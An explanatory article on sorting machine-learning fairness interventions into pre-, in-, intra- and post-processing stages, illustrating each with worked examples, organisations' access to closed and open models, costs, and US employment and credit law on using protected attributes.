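# Classifying fairness interventions by pipeline stage: pre-, in-, intra- and post-processing

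## What fairness interventions change and where they act

Banks, employers, courts and hospitals use machine-learning systems to help decide who gets a loan, a job, bail or medical care. These systems learn from records of past cases and tend to reproduce any unequal treatment reflected in them. A fairness intervention is a deliberate change that makes a system treat groups more evenly. The groups differ in a protected attribute, which is a characteristic, such as sex, race or age, that should not lead to unequal treatment.

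Researchers have published hundreds of fairness interventions and usually sort them by where they act: on the data, the training, the trained model or its outputs. Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning*, say this scheme is popular for practical reasons, because a method's stage affects what data it needs, whether anyone has to pay for retraining, and what regulation allows.

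### From data to decision

*Techniques for Discrimination-Free Predictive Models* (Kamiran, Calders and Pechenizkiy, 2013) uses an invented running example of a bank that wants to attract wealthy customers. The bank's data are records of its current clients, each with a few attributes and a label, + for a high income and − for a low one. In training, a learning algorithm searches the data for patterns that connect the attributes to the label. The result is a trained model, a fixed rule that in a neural network consists of a large set of numbers called weights. Given a new person's attributes, the model computes an output, here a score between 0 and 1 that estimates the probability of a high income. The bank then makes its decision by comparing the score with a cut-off, and sends a special offer to everyone above it.

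A model's output, such as a score of 0.66, becomes a decision only when someone picks a cut-off, usually 0.5. According to *Classification*, a chapter of an online textbook on fairness in machine learning, 0.5 is right when the two possible mistakes are equally bad, and a bank that loses more from one kind of mistake should move the cut-off.

The chapter by Kamiran and colleagues has ten clients. Their scores come from a Naive Bayes model, a simple probabilistic classifier. (The labels M1 to F5 are not in the original.)

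| Person | Sex | Ethnicity | Highest degree | Job type | Income label | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | male | native | university | board | + | 0.99 |
| M2 | male | native | high school | board | + | 0.90 |
| M3 | male | native | university | education | + | 0.92 |
| M4 | male | non-native | university | healthcare | + | 0.76 |
| M5 | male | non-native | none | healthcare | − | 0.44 |
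| F1 | female | non-native | high school | board | − | 0.09 |
| F2 | female | native | university | education | − | 0.66 |
| F3 | female | native | none | healthcare | + | 0.66 |
| F4 | female | non-native | high school | education | − | 0.02 |
| F5 | female | native | university | board | + | 0.92 |

Four of the five men have the positive label, and two of the five women.

### Measuring the difference between groups

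The simplest measure is the selection-rate gap, the difference between two groups in the share that receives the favourable decision. Write Ŷ = 1 for a favourable decision and A for the protected attribute, and read the vertical bar as "among those with":

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = male) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = female)

Demographic parity holds when the gap is zero. The gap can also be calculated from the labels in a dataset, before any model exists. For the labels in the table, it is 4/5 − 2/5, or 40 percentage points. With a cut-off of 0.5, the model selects four men and three women (F2, F3 and F5), so the gap in its decisions is 20 points.

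Equalized odds takes the true label into account. With Y = 1 for a person who really has a high income and Y = 0 for one who does not, it requires two equalities:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = male) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = female)

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = male) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = female)

The first line compares true positive rates, the share of high earners whom the model correctly selects. Among the ten clients, the model selects all four high-earning men and both high-earning women, so both rates are 100%. The second line compares false positive rates, the share of low earners whom the model selects by mistake. The model rejects the only low-earning man, M5, but selects one of the three low-earning women, F2, so the rates differ, at 0 for men and 1/3 for women. These rates have little statistical meaning with so few people, but the example shows that a model can meet one half of equalized odds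 and miss the other.

The error in F2's case benefits her, since she gets an offer that her income does not warrant. If the bank were predicting loan defaults, a "positive" would mean a predicted default, and a false positive could lead the bank to refuse her the loan. *Classification* warns that this reversal often causes confusion.

Could the bank satisfy both measures at once? Not with a useful model, and the reason takes only a line of algebra. Let p be the share of a group that has the positive label. The group's selection rate is then

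TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p)

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. Under equalized odds these two rates are the same for men and women, so subtracting the women's selection rate from the men's leaves

gap = (TPR − FPR) × (p for men − p for women) = (TPR − FPR) × 0.4

The gap disappears only if TPR equals FPR, in which case the model selects low earners at the same rate as high earners and so fails to distinguish them. A perfect model, with a TPR of 1 and an FPR of 0, would satisfy equalized odds but keep the whole 40-point gap. Anyone choosing an intervention therefore has to choose a measure first, because a method that succeeds on one may well fail on the other.

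Both measures can also mislead. A selection-rate gap can arise without unfair treatment. For example, a university may admit 36% of men and 24% of women because more women applied to medicine, which is harder to get into. Equal selection rates can also hide unfair treatment. *Classification* gives the example of a company that hires at the same rate from two groups but chooses carefully from one and carelessly from the other. The people hired from the second group will then perform worse, giving that group a poor track record. Equalized odds would detect this problem, but it relies on the true label, so equal error rates are weak evidence of fairness where that label reflects past injustice.

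### Why deleting the protected attribute does not suffice

Deleting the column for the protected attribute before training seldom works, because other columns carry much of the same information. Kamiran and colleagues give the example of the German Credit dataset, a public set of records on loan applicants and the ratings they received. The ratings correlate with age. Deleting age does not remove the age discrimination, since the records also show whether each applicant owns a home, which is a good predictor of age. An algorithm that tries to reproduce the old ratings can use home ownership in place of age. Kamiran and colleagues compare this with redlining, in which banks marked off districts on a map and refused to invest there, which let them turn people away by race while looking only at addresses.

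A stand-in of this kind can be weak. *Classification* gives the example of visits to Pinterest, which in the United States had a small statistical correlation with being female. One such clue is nearly useless for guessing a person's sex, but a full browsing history contains a great many, which together make an accurate guess feasible. With data that rich, a model trained without the protected attribute can end up computing essentially the same function as one trained with it.

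Kamiran and colleagues also measured the effect by training an ordinary decision tree, a model that sorts people by a series of questions, on the Adult dataset of 48,842 people. The task was to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. The selection-rate gap between men and women was 19.45 points in the data and still 16.65 points in the tree's output, even though the tree made its predictions without using sex.

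Deleting home ownership and every other column that correlates with age would also remove much of the information that makes the model useful. Hajian and Domingo-Ferrer (2013) advise against such deletion for this reason in *Direct and Indirect Discrimination Prevention Methods*. A more selective intervention is needed somewhere between the data and the decision.

### The four stages

The quickest way to place a method is to look at what it starts from and what it produces.

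| Stage | Starts from | Produces | At the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-processing | a dataset | a changed dataset | change some labels, or give some clients more weight, before training |
| In-processing | a dataset and a training procedure | a fairer model | alter the algorithm so that it avoids separating men from women |
| Intra-processing | a trained model | a changed model | adjust the weights of the finished model |
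| Post-processing | a model's outputs | changed outputs | set different cut-offs for men and women |

People sometimes confuse pre-processing with in-processing because both end in a newly trained model. After pre-processing, the bank can run any standard learning algorithm on the corrected records, whereas in-processing needs an algorithm modified for fairness. Post-processing doesn't require training the model. It uses a rule to turn the model's scores into decisions, and the bank can apply that rule without knowing how the model works.

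Intra-processing has two meanings. *Intra-Processing Methods for Debiasing Neural Networks* (Savani, White and Govindarajulu, 2020) introduced the term for turning a trained network into a fairer one, typically by updating its weights. The survey *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues, 2024; first circulated in 2023) uses it for changing how a trained language model behaves at inference (when it is in use), without further training.

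An organisation can intervene at more than one stage. It might reweight its records, train a model on them, and then adjust the decision cut-offs.

### Where the division came from

The scheme began in data mining research with three stages. In a 2013 book chapter, Kamiran and colleagues used a figure to group their techniques under input, learning and output. In the next chapter, Hajian and Domingo-Ferrer call the stages pre-processing, in-processing and post-processing, and credit the grouping to a 2010 paper by Ruggieri and colleagues.

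The third name, post-processing, has since changed its meaning. In both chapters it meant changing the model. The main example from Kamiran and colleagues is leaf relabelling. A decision tree divides people into final groups, called leaves, and gives everyone in a leaf the same label. Leaf relabelling takes a trained tree and flips the labels of the leaves where doing so reduces the selection-rate gap most for the least loss of accuracy. Benítez-Peña and colleagues instead define post-processing as adjusting outputs without changing the data or the model, which excludes leaf relabelling. Because it changes a trained model, leaf relabelling is closer to what Savani and colleagues named intra-processing seven years later. Someone who reads the older papers for advice may therefore find that a "post-processing" method from 2013 requires changing a model they can only query.

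The boundary between in-processing and post-processing was already unclear in 2016. *Algorithmic Bias*, a tutorial that Hajian, Bonchi and Castillo gave that year at KDD, a large data-mining conference, places pre-, in- and post-processing along a chain from data through algorithm and model to decision. Its slides list leaf relabelling under both in-processing and post-processing.

Software toolkits then brought the scheme to practitioners. *AI Fairness 360* (Bellamy, Dey and colleagues, 2018) describes an open-source IBM toolkit that included nine intervention algorithms, organized by stage as three paths to a fair prediction. In the code, all three kinds of algorithm take in one dataset and return another. The IBM team still showed users the stages separately because the choice affects them, and noted that many earlier libraries had not made this distinction. *Exploring How Machine Learning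 Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (2022) presented the IBM toolkit alongside Fairlearn, which Microsoft Research started and a volunteer community now maintains.

Researchers still commonly divide interventions into three stages. According to Benítez-Peña and colleagues, a review of 341 studies by Hort and colleagues found 123 on pre-processing, 212 on in-processing and 56 on post-processing. These add up to 391, so some studies must fall under more than one stage.

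## Working out which stages you can reach

An organisation can use an intervention only if it can change whatever that intervention acts on. The practical first step is therefore to list what it can change:

- the training data, which pre-processing changes
- the training run, meaning the algorithm and the objective it optimises, which in-processing changes
- the weights of the trained model, which intra-processing in the 2020 sense changes
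- the activations (the intermediate values a network computes while processing one input) and the logits (the raw scores a language model gives every possible next token, or piece of text, before they become probabilities), which intra-processing in the 2023 sense typically changes
- the finished outputs, which post-processing changes

Anyone who has the weights can usually reach everything below them on the list, because they can run the model themselves. They may not have access to what is above the weights, since many organisations use models whose training data they have never seen. Access also limits what an organisation can measure. Gallegos and colleagues sort their fairness metrics for language models partly by whether the user can read the model's token probabilities or only the text it generates.

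The organisation also needs suitable records. In-, intra- and post-processing methods, as Savani and colleagues define them, all need validation data (cases with known outcomes, set aside for checking the model). Even post-processing, which needs the least access to the model, depends on past cases that show each person's group and, for a measure such as equalized odds, the true outcome. An employer that has never recorded its applicants' ethnicity cannot work out a cut-off for each ethnic group. The law may also restrict how an employer uses such records.

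### Four organisations

A bank that trains its own credit model can change nearly everything on the list, because it owns the records, runs the training, holds the finished model and turns the scores into decisions. Intra-processing in the 2020 sense assumes a neural network, so a bank that uses a decision tree would need something like leaf relabelling instead. The 2023 sense doesn't apply, because a credit model doesn't generate text.

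The second case is a firm that fine-tunes an open-weight language model, whose developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller dataset. The firm didn't choose the text used in the original training and can't afford to repeat that training. It chooses the fine-tuning data and objective, and because it runs the model on its own computers, it can also alter activations and logits as the model runs. A firm that rents the same model from a hosting company can do only what the host's interface allows.

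A hospital that buys a classifier from a vendor and receives only a risk score for each patient can use only post-processing. It can set its own cut-offs if it knows its patients' groups and what later happened to them. If the vendor sends only "high risk" or "low risk", the hospital cannot change the cut-off and can only overrule individual flags or have a clinician review them. Outside auditors work under similar limits. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) notes that an auditor in hiring or credit scoring typically sees the inputs, the protected attributes and the resulting ranking, but not the model's internal scoring function.

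Ferrara also warns that standard fairness measures often show gaps in small groups that are essentially noise. If a single hospital has 40 patients from a minority group, each of them moves that group's selection rate by 2.5 percentage points, and a cut-off tuned on those 40 may do badly on the next 40.

The last case is an employer that screens job applications with a closed language model. The provider keeps the weights and runs the model. The employer can change the prompt, which is the text it sends through an interface, and can filter, correct or review the text it gets back. Gallegos and colleagues define pre-processing as modifying a model's inputs, so changing the prompt counts as pre-processing even though the training data stay the same.

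| Stage | Bank with its own credit model | Firm fine-tuning an open-weight model | Hospital receiving a vendor's scores | Employer calling a closed language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-processing | Open: it owns the training records | Partly open: it controls the fine-tuning data and prompts, but not the original text | Closed: the vendor holds the training data | Partly open: it controls the prompts |
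| In-processing | Open: it runs the training | Partly open: it controls the fine-tuning, but not the original training | Closed: the vendor runs the training | Closed: the provider runs the training |
| Intra-processing, 2020 sense | Open if the model is a neural network | Open: it holds the weights | Closed: the vendor holds the weights | Closed, unless the provider sells fine-tuning |
| Intra-processing, 2023 sense | Not applicable | Open: it runs the model itself | Not applicable | Closed, unless the interface has a setting that alters logits |
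| Post-processing | Open: it sets the cut-offs | Open: it handles the text before users see it | Open: it can set cut-offs on the scores | Open: it can filter, rewrite or review the text |

### What closed models expose in late 2026

The employer's options depend on the provider. OpenAI, for example, is phasing out its fine-tuning service. In May 2026 it shut out organisations that had never used the service, and in July those that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. From 6 January 2027, the remaining customers will not be able to start new fine-tuning jobs. They can keep using the models they have already fine-tuned until OpenAI retires the underlying base model.

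Some fine-tuned models will soon be shut down. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, a guide to training a model on examples of correct responses, lists three base models: GPT-4.1 and its mini and nano versions. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the nano version was due to shut down on 23 October 2026, together with customers' fine-tuned copies. The other two are due to shut down on 14 January 2027. An employer that fine-tuned GPT-4.1 in early December 2026 to treat applicants more evenly could therefore use the resulting model for less than six weeks.

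The interface to Anthropic's Claude models does not currently offer fine-tuning, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*, but customers can ask their contact at the company about it. Google has offered fine-tuning for at least one closed model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which has a listed shutdown date of 17 October 2026. In *Supervised fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro endpoints*, a post on Google's developer forum, someone who runs a production service on a fine-tuned version of the model asks whether it will stop working on that date and whether any newer Gemini model will support fine-tuning.

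A closed model may also expose log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities it gave to the tokens it wrote or might have written. The employer can use these much like scores. Suppose the employer asks whether an applicant meets the requirements for a job, and the model answers "yes" for two people. If "yes" had a log-probability of −0.05 for the first applicant and −0.60 for the second, the model gave it a probability of about 95% in one case (e^−0.05 ≈ 0.95) and 55% in the other (e^−0.60 ≈ 0.55). The employer can then put a cut-off between them, as the bank does with its scores, but would still have to check against real outcomes whether these probabilities are related to how suitable an applicant is.

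Many of the newest models do not provide these numbers. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers have to remove the log-probability settings whenever reasoning (the intermediate work a model does before it answers) is on. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol cannot run with reasoning off, so they never return log-probabilities. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna can, so the employer has to choose between log-probabilities and reasoning. This may change with each release. OpenAI's *Changelog* records that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol came out on 17 November, and an employer that switches to them has to check their settings.

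Since October, OpenAI has also sold a faster service, the Decisions API, which returns answers in a fixed form instead of free text. These answers are easier to count and compare between groups, but the employer still receives only finished outputs.

Reading log-probabilities helps with post-processing, but intra-processing in the 2023 sense requires changing the logits. The closest setting an interface may offer is logit bias, which raises or lowers the scores of chosen tokens. Anthropic lets developers send requests to Claude in OpenAI's format, mainly for testing, but its *OpenAI SDK compatibility* lists logit bias and both log-probability settings as ignored. Most unsupported settings produce no error message, so an employer could move its code from OpenAI to Anthropic and still believe that a correction built on logit bias was working.

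### What each stage costs

Interventions on the data or the training require retraining. This may be easy for the bank, since an ordinary computer can train a model on tens of thousands of loan records in minutes. Savani and colleagues point out that pre- and in-processing would mean retraining a large neural network from scratch, which was one of their reasons for proposing a fourth stage. They also found that networks trained for accuracy from different random starting values differed much more in bias than in accuracy. A retrained model therefore needs a new fairness test, even if it is just as accurate as the old one.

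Prompts and filters need no training, but they add time or expense to every request. A longer prompt takes longer to process. Asking several models and combining their answers multiplies both the delay and the cost. Fine-tuning adds no delay, because the model stays the same size.

A change to a model's weights reaches every application that uses the model, whereas a change to a prompt affects only the application that sends it. An employer that uses one model to write job adverts and to rank applications therefore has to correct and test each use separately if it relies on prompts. OpenAI used to let customers store a prompt centrally and reuse it, but it scheduled that feature to shut down on 30 November 2026 and advised customers to move their prompts into their own application code. An employer can still keep one shared prompt in its own code, but it has to make sure that every application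 uses it. Separate corrections have an advantage if the adverts and the ranking call for different fairness measures, because a change to the weights imposes one compromise on both.

Vendor updates can undo a correction that the customer has made around the model. Suppose the hospital selects patients from group A who score above 0.60 and patients from group B who score above 0.52, because these cut-offs select 10% of each group. The vendor then releases a version that raises every score in group B by 0.05 and leaves group A's scores unchanged. Everyone in group B who used to score between 0.47 and 0.52 is now selected as well, so the hospital has a selection-rate gap in the other direction. It has to collect new scores and recalculate the cut-offs.

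Language models are updated often. OpenAI's policy is to give at least six months' notice before retiring a generally available model, unless safety or compliance requires it to act sooner. For GPT-4.1, however, it lists a notice date of 14 October 2026, three months before the shutdown. It advises customers to run representative requests through both the old and new models and compare outputs, response time and cost. An employer should also compare selection rates by group. A model can also change without a new name. In September OpenAI fixed a fault in how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna processed images, and recommended that customers who send images run their evaluations again.

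Such tests also need to be repeated. Anthropic warns that identical inputs can produce different outputs even at temperature 0, the least random setting. If the employer sends each application through the model only once and finds a small gap, it can't tell how much of the gap would disappear on a second run.

### The UK government's ratings

*LLM Bias*, guidance that the UK government published in 2026, compares five techniques for language models. The table below gives its ratings and adds what an organisation must change or obtain to use each one.

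| Technique | Requires | Compute cost | Added delay | Risk to usefulness | Bias reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt engineering | the prompt | minimal | low | low | moderate |
| Content filtering | the outputs | low | low | medium | moderate |
| Demographic fine-tuning | the weights, or a provider's fine-tuning service | high | none | low | high |
| Debiasing by reinforcement learning from human feedback | the weights | very high | none | medium | high |
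| Multi-model consensus | outputs from several models | high | high | low | high |

Demographic fine-tuning trains the model further on data that represent neglected groups more evenly. According to the guidance, as few as 30,000 examples can reduce bias scores significantly. Reinforcement learning from human feedback rewards the model for outputs that people prefer, and here it penalises stereotypes. A classifier that detects bias can supply the rewards, because people could not judge enough outputs by hand.

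An organisation that can reach only prompts and outputs has one option rated "high" for reducing bias, multi-model consensus, which adds to the cost of every request. The guidance recommends starting with cheap measures, using prompt engineering everywhere, then adding output filtering and logging for riskier uses and changes to the model for critical ones. This is sensible advice for an organisation that does not yet know how large its problem is. But the guidance gives no measurements to support its ratings, so they are more useful for deciding what to try first than for predicting how much a technique will reduce bias.

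The guidance also includes a risk matrix that sets required measures for each level of risk. Employment screening starts at "high" risk, where the measures include demographic fine-tuning, although the advice is to reserve changes to the model for critical uses. If the model writes open-ended assessments of applicants, the risk rises one level to "critical", because the guidance considers open-ended formats especially prone to bias. Reinforcement learning is then required too. An employer that uses a closed model with no fine-tuning service can do neither. It can meet other requirements at that level, such as human approval of every decision and an appeals process for applicants, but to meet all of them it would have to switch to a model whose weights it can change.

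An organisation should therefore check which stages it can reach before it signs a contract. Before signing, the hospital can still ask its vendor for scores instead of flags, advance notice of updates, and an explanation of what the classifier predicts.

### Deciding what to predict

The last of those requests concerns the choice of what the model will predict, which comes before all four stages. If that choice is wrong, a fairness intervention at any stage starts from the wrong target.

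The best-known example is a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to find patients who would benefit from extra care, such as more attention from nurses. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied it in *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations*. The algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost, on the assumption that the patients in greatest need cost the most. It did not use race as an input.

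Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large teaching hospital with their health records. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile were automatically considered for the programme. At that threshold, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients (4.8 against 3.8). The algorithm predicted cost about equally well for both groups. But equally sick Black patients cost around $1,800 a year less than white patients, partly because they had poorer access to care, so the algorithm scored them as less needy. In a simulation that equalised health between the races at the threshold, the Black share of the patients automatically considered rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

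The researchers then trained new models that differed only in what they predicted. In a test sample, 14.1% of patients scoring above the 97th percentile were Black when the model predicted cost, compared with 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. Working with the algorithm's manufacturer, they also tried a target that combined health with cost, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%.

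A hospital could have only partly repaired this by post-processing. A lower cut-off for Black patients would have brought more of them into the programme, but the scores would still have ranked patients by expected cost, so the hospital would have picked the most expensive Black patients rather than the sickest. Equalized odds would not have helped either if the hospital had used cost as the true outcome. Only the manufacturer could change the target. The hospital did, however, have the data it needed to find the fault: the scores, its patients' race and their medical records.

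Black, Naidu and colleagues (2023) argue more generally in *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-Aware ML Fairness* that work on bias often treats a symptom, by picking a fairness measure and enforcing it on the data, in the optimisation or on the outputs. Pipeline-aware fairness means looking through a system's many design choices for the one that causes the disparity, and changing it. These choices include how to turn a practical problem into a prediction task and which data to collect. The researchers concede that this approach is hard to carry out because few methods exist for it, and they report that even people with specialised training struggle to guess how a particular design choice will affect a model's behaviour.

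An organisation like the bank can act on this argument most easily, because it makes most of these choices itself. The hospital may know the cause of a disparity but be unable to remove it, in which case reducing the disparity is still better than doing nothing. The employer has more options than the access table suggests, because it decides what to ask the model. If it asks a language model whether an applicant would fit in with the current team, it has chosen a target that favours people who resemble that team. It could instead ask whether the application shows the qualifications listed in the advert, which requires no access to the model beyond the ability to prompt it.

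## Protected attributes at each stage and what the law allows

Nearly every fairness intervention requires knowing people's protected attributes at some point, if only to check whether the gap between groups has narrowed. Interventions differ in when they need this information. A bank that corrects its training data needs to know the sex of past clients, while a bank that sets separate cut-offs for men and women also needs to know the sex of every new applicant and use it in the decision. The law usually treats using sex to decide on applicants much more strictly than using it to correct training data.

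### When each stage needs the attribute

| Intervention | Stage | In the training data | In validation data | For each new person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighing or relabelling records | Pre-processing | yes | to check the result | no |
| Adding a fairness penalty to training | In-processing | yes | to check the result | usually no |
| Adjusting a trained network's weights | Intra-processing, 2020 sense | no | yes | usually no |
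| One new cut-off for everyone | Post-processing | no | yes | no |
| A separate cut-off for each group | Post-processing | no | yes | yes |

Once the bank has reweighted its past records, it can drop the column for sex before training and doesn't need to ask new applicants their sex. An organisation that adjusts a finished network needs the attribute only in its validation data. It might get these data from volunteers, although they may differ from everyone else.

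Changing a language model's prompt or its behaviour at inference often requires the protected attribute only for testing. An employer can invent applications that differ only in the applicant's name and compare the model's answers, without collecting anyone's personal data.

The stage doesn't fully determine whether a method needs the protected attribute when a decision is made. Some pre-processing methods rewrite records differently for each group, so the organisation has to know each new applicant's group to rewrite their record the same way. Training a separate model for each group is in-processing, but it also needs the attribute at decision time.

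### Employment in the United States

American law distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected attribute, whether openly or through a stand-in chosen for that purpose. Disparate impact means using a practice that looks neutral but disadvantages one group without sufficient justification. An employer that ignores a gap in selection rates risks a disparate impact claim, but closing the gap with separate cut-offs for each group risks a disparate treatment claim.

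Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers both. The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). A statement from the *Meeting of May 16, 2007* (2007) of the EEOC, the federal agency that enforces Title VII, describes the case. On the day Title VII took effect, Duke Power began to require satisfactory scores on two aptitude tests from anyone who wanted to transfer out of its Labor Department. White employees did far better on the company's requirements than Black employees. The Court held that the tests were lawful only if they were related to the job.

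Congress wrote disparate-impact liability into Title VII in 1991. As an EEOC document explains, once an applicant has shown a disparate impact, the employer must prove that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even then, the applicant can win by showing that the employer refused an alternative that would have met its needs with less disparate impact. An employer that turns down an equally good model with a smaller gap between groups therefore takes a legal risk.

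The Civil Rights Act of 1991 also banned the most direct way to correct group disparities in test results. Under 42 U.S.C. § 2000e-2(l), an employer selecting people for jobs or promotion may not adjust the scores of employment-related tests, use different cut-offs or otherwise alter the results on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Congress was reacting to public employment services that had ranked job seekers on an aptitude test by their percentile within their own racial group. The ban has no exception for helping a disadvantaged group. It does not cover age or disability, which other statutes protect.

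An employer that uses a model to score applicants' CVs and compares the scores with a cut-off should assume that the ban applies, because this is very similar to giving them a test. Lawyers can still argue over whether the model's score is an "employment related test", since Congress didn't have machine learning in mind.

Executive Order 14281 of April 2025 directs federal agencies to eliminate disparate impact from their guidance, regulations and enforcement, according to NCLC (2026), a consumer-law organisation. The order cannot repeal a statute, so job applicants can still bring disparate-impact claims themselves under Title VII.

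### Training with the attribute and deciding without it

Some methods appear to avoid both risks by using the protected attribute to train the model but never giving it to the finished model. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, call these methods disparate learning processes. Reweighing, relabelling and fairness penalties all qualify, as long as the finished model is group-blind.

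The legal case for preferring group-blind methods draws on *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven had discarded the results of a firefighter promotion exam because white candidates had done much better than Black candidates. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment, since the city lacked strong evidence that it would otherwise have lost a disparate-impact case. The Court also said that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that everyone has a fair chance. A group-blind method resembles test design because the developer makes the correction before any applicant has a score. Two applicants with identical records then get the same decision, whatever their sex.

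Lipton and colleagues reply that the difference may be only formal. Suppose the other columns in the data, x, reveal a person's sex exactly, so that sex = g(x) for some function g. Any rule f(x, sex) can then be rewritten as f(x, g(x)), so a group-blind model can make exactly the same decisions as a model with separate cut-offs. In their view, it should be no less legally suspect. They concede that an exact match is unlikely. More often, the other columns reveal sex only in part, and the method then helps people who resemble women in the data, whether or not they are women.

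Lipton and colleagues first demonstrated this with 2,000 simulated job applicants. Past hiring had depended only on work experience, which averaged about 5 years for women and 11 for men. An applicant with 10.2 years had an even chance of being hired. The women also tended to have longer hair, which had played no part in hiring. Lipton and colleagues then trained a group-blind model with a published in-processing method by Zafar and colleagues. The model nearly equalised the hiring rates by rewarding long hair. It rejected several women with more than 12 years' experience because their hair was short, and selected several long-haired men who would not have been hired on experience alone.

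The second experiment used real records of about 9,000 applicants to a master's programme in computer science. Men and women had been admitted at nearly the same rate, so the researchers added discrimination by relabelling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. The other columns, such as country and research interests, predicted sex only slightly better than chance. Even so, the group-blind method changed 43 decisions in the test data from admission to rejection, and five of those applicants were women whose records resembled men's.

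*Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) argues that a group-blind method can admit more women by favouring fields that more women have historically chosen, such as human-computer interaction, over male-dominated ones such as machine learning. This leaves a woman who wants to enter machine learning worse off, and may reinforce the pattern the method was supposed to correct.

Separate cut-offs avoid these distortions because they keep the ranking within each group. Lipton and colleagues prove that, for constraints on selection rates, they are also at least as accurate as a group-blind rule with the same selection rates. Suppose an applicant has probability p of being a good hire. Accepting rather than rejecting them changes the expected number of correct decisions by p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. Accepting someone with p = 0.45 therefore lowers that number by 0.10, while accepting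 someone with p = 0.30 lowers it by 0.40. The most accurate way to reach any given selection rate for women is to accept the women with the highest p, and the same holds for men. A group-blind rule with the same two selection rates can equal this accuracy only by making the same decisions.

The researchers also compared the two approaches on five public datasets, setting the separate cut-offs to match the accuracy of the group-blind method. The figures below give one group's selection rate as a percentage of the other's, so 100 means parity.

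| Dataset | Groups defined by | No intervention | Group-blind method | Separate cut-offs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | sex | 31 | 29 | 53 |
| Bank marketing | marital status | 82 | 102 | 100 |
| Credit default | sex | 88 | 85 | 100 |
| Employees leaving | marital status | 65 | 69 | 100 |
| Customers leaving | marital status | 49 | 84 | 100 |

The group-blind method moved results further from parity on two of the five datasets, and on the credit data its accuracy also fell from 82% to 74%. These figures come from a single method that relies on an approximation, so other group-blind methods may do better. The theorem limits all of them, but it assumes the true probabilities are known and doesn't cover every fairness measure.

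For an American employer, the theorem mainly shows what is lost under the 1991 ban, since the ban forbids the better rule. The finding about harm within groups is more useful. Before adopting a group-blind method, the employer can run both it and the uncorrected model on past applicants, then check which women only the group-blind method would reject, and why. The employer should also be wary of adding columns that predict sex but say little about job performance. Lipton and colleagues warn that developers have an incentive to include such columns because they improve a group-blind method's results.

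### Credit in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination in lending, and Regulation B sets out the details. A lender generally may not ask applicants about their race, colour, religion, national origin or sex, or consider these attributes in a credit decision. It therefore can't set separate cut-offs by race or sex for ordinary loans. But mortgage lenders must collect some of this information for monitoring, and any lender may collect it for a self-test that meets the regulation's conditions. A statistically sound scoring system may use age, as long as age doesn't count against applicants aged 62 or over.

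On 22 April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a rule that removed the "effects test", the basis for disparate-impact claims, from Regulation B. The rule also states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability (CFPB, *12 CFR Part 1002*). According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), the rule took effect on 21 July, and it is unclear whether courts will agree with the bureau. The National Consumer Law Center objects that the effects test had been in the regulation since 1977 and had the support of Congress and the courts. Home loans also fall under the Fair Housing Act, which the Supreme Court held in 2015 to cover disparate impact.

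The rule does not make separate cut-offs easier to use, and it narrows an existing exception for special purpose credit programmes, through which lenders can direct credit to disadvantaged groups. Lenders may no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex as the characteristic that participants share. A bank that wants to narrow a gap between men and women therefore faces less federal pressure to do so than in 2025, and has fewer lawful ways to use sex in the decision itself.

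### Estimating an attribute that nobody recorded

A lender that has never asked for its customers' race may try to estimate it. The best-known method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which combines census figures on surnames with census figures on neighbourhoods. For each racial group r it calculates

P(r | surname, neighbourhood) ∝ P(r | surname) × P(neighbourhood | r)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the lender computes the product for every group and then scales the results so that they add up to 1.

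Suppose, in an invented example with only two groups, that 60% of people with an applicant's surname are Black and 40% are white. The applicant's neighbourhood contains 1 in every 100,000 of the country's Black residents and 4 in every 100,000 of its white residents. The products are 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for Black and 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 for white, so the estimated probability that the applicant is Black is 0.6 / 2.2, or about 27%, compared with 60% from the surname alone. The formula assumes that surname and neighbourhood are unrelated within each racial group.

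Such estimates go wrong in predictable ways. Many Black and white Americans share surnames, so surnames distinguish these two groups poorly. A person who takes a spouse's surname may be assigned the spouse's ethnicity. Sex is usually estimated from the first name, which fails for names that both men and women use.

These errors also distort the measured gap. Suppose that 90% of the people labelled white are white, 70% of those labelled Black are Black, and the mistakes are unrelated to the lender's decisions. The measured gap is then the true gap multiplied by 0.9 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.6, so a gap of 20 points appears as 12.

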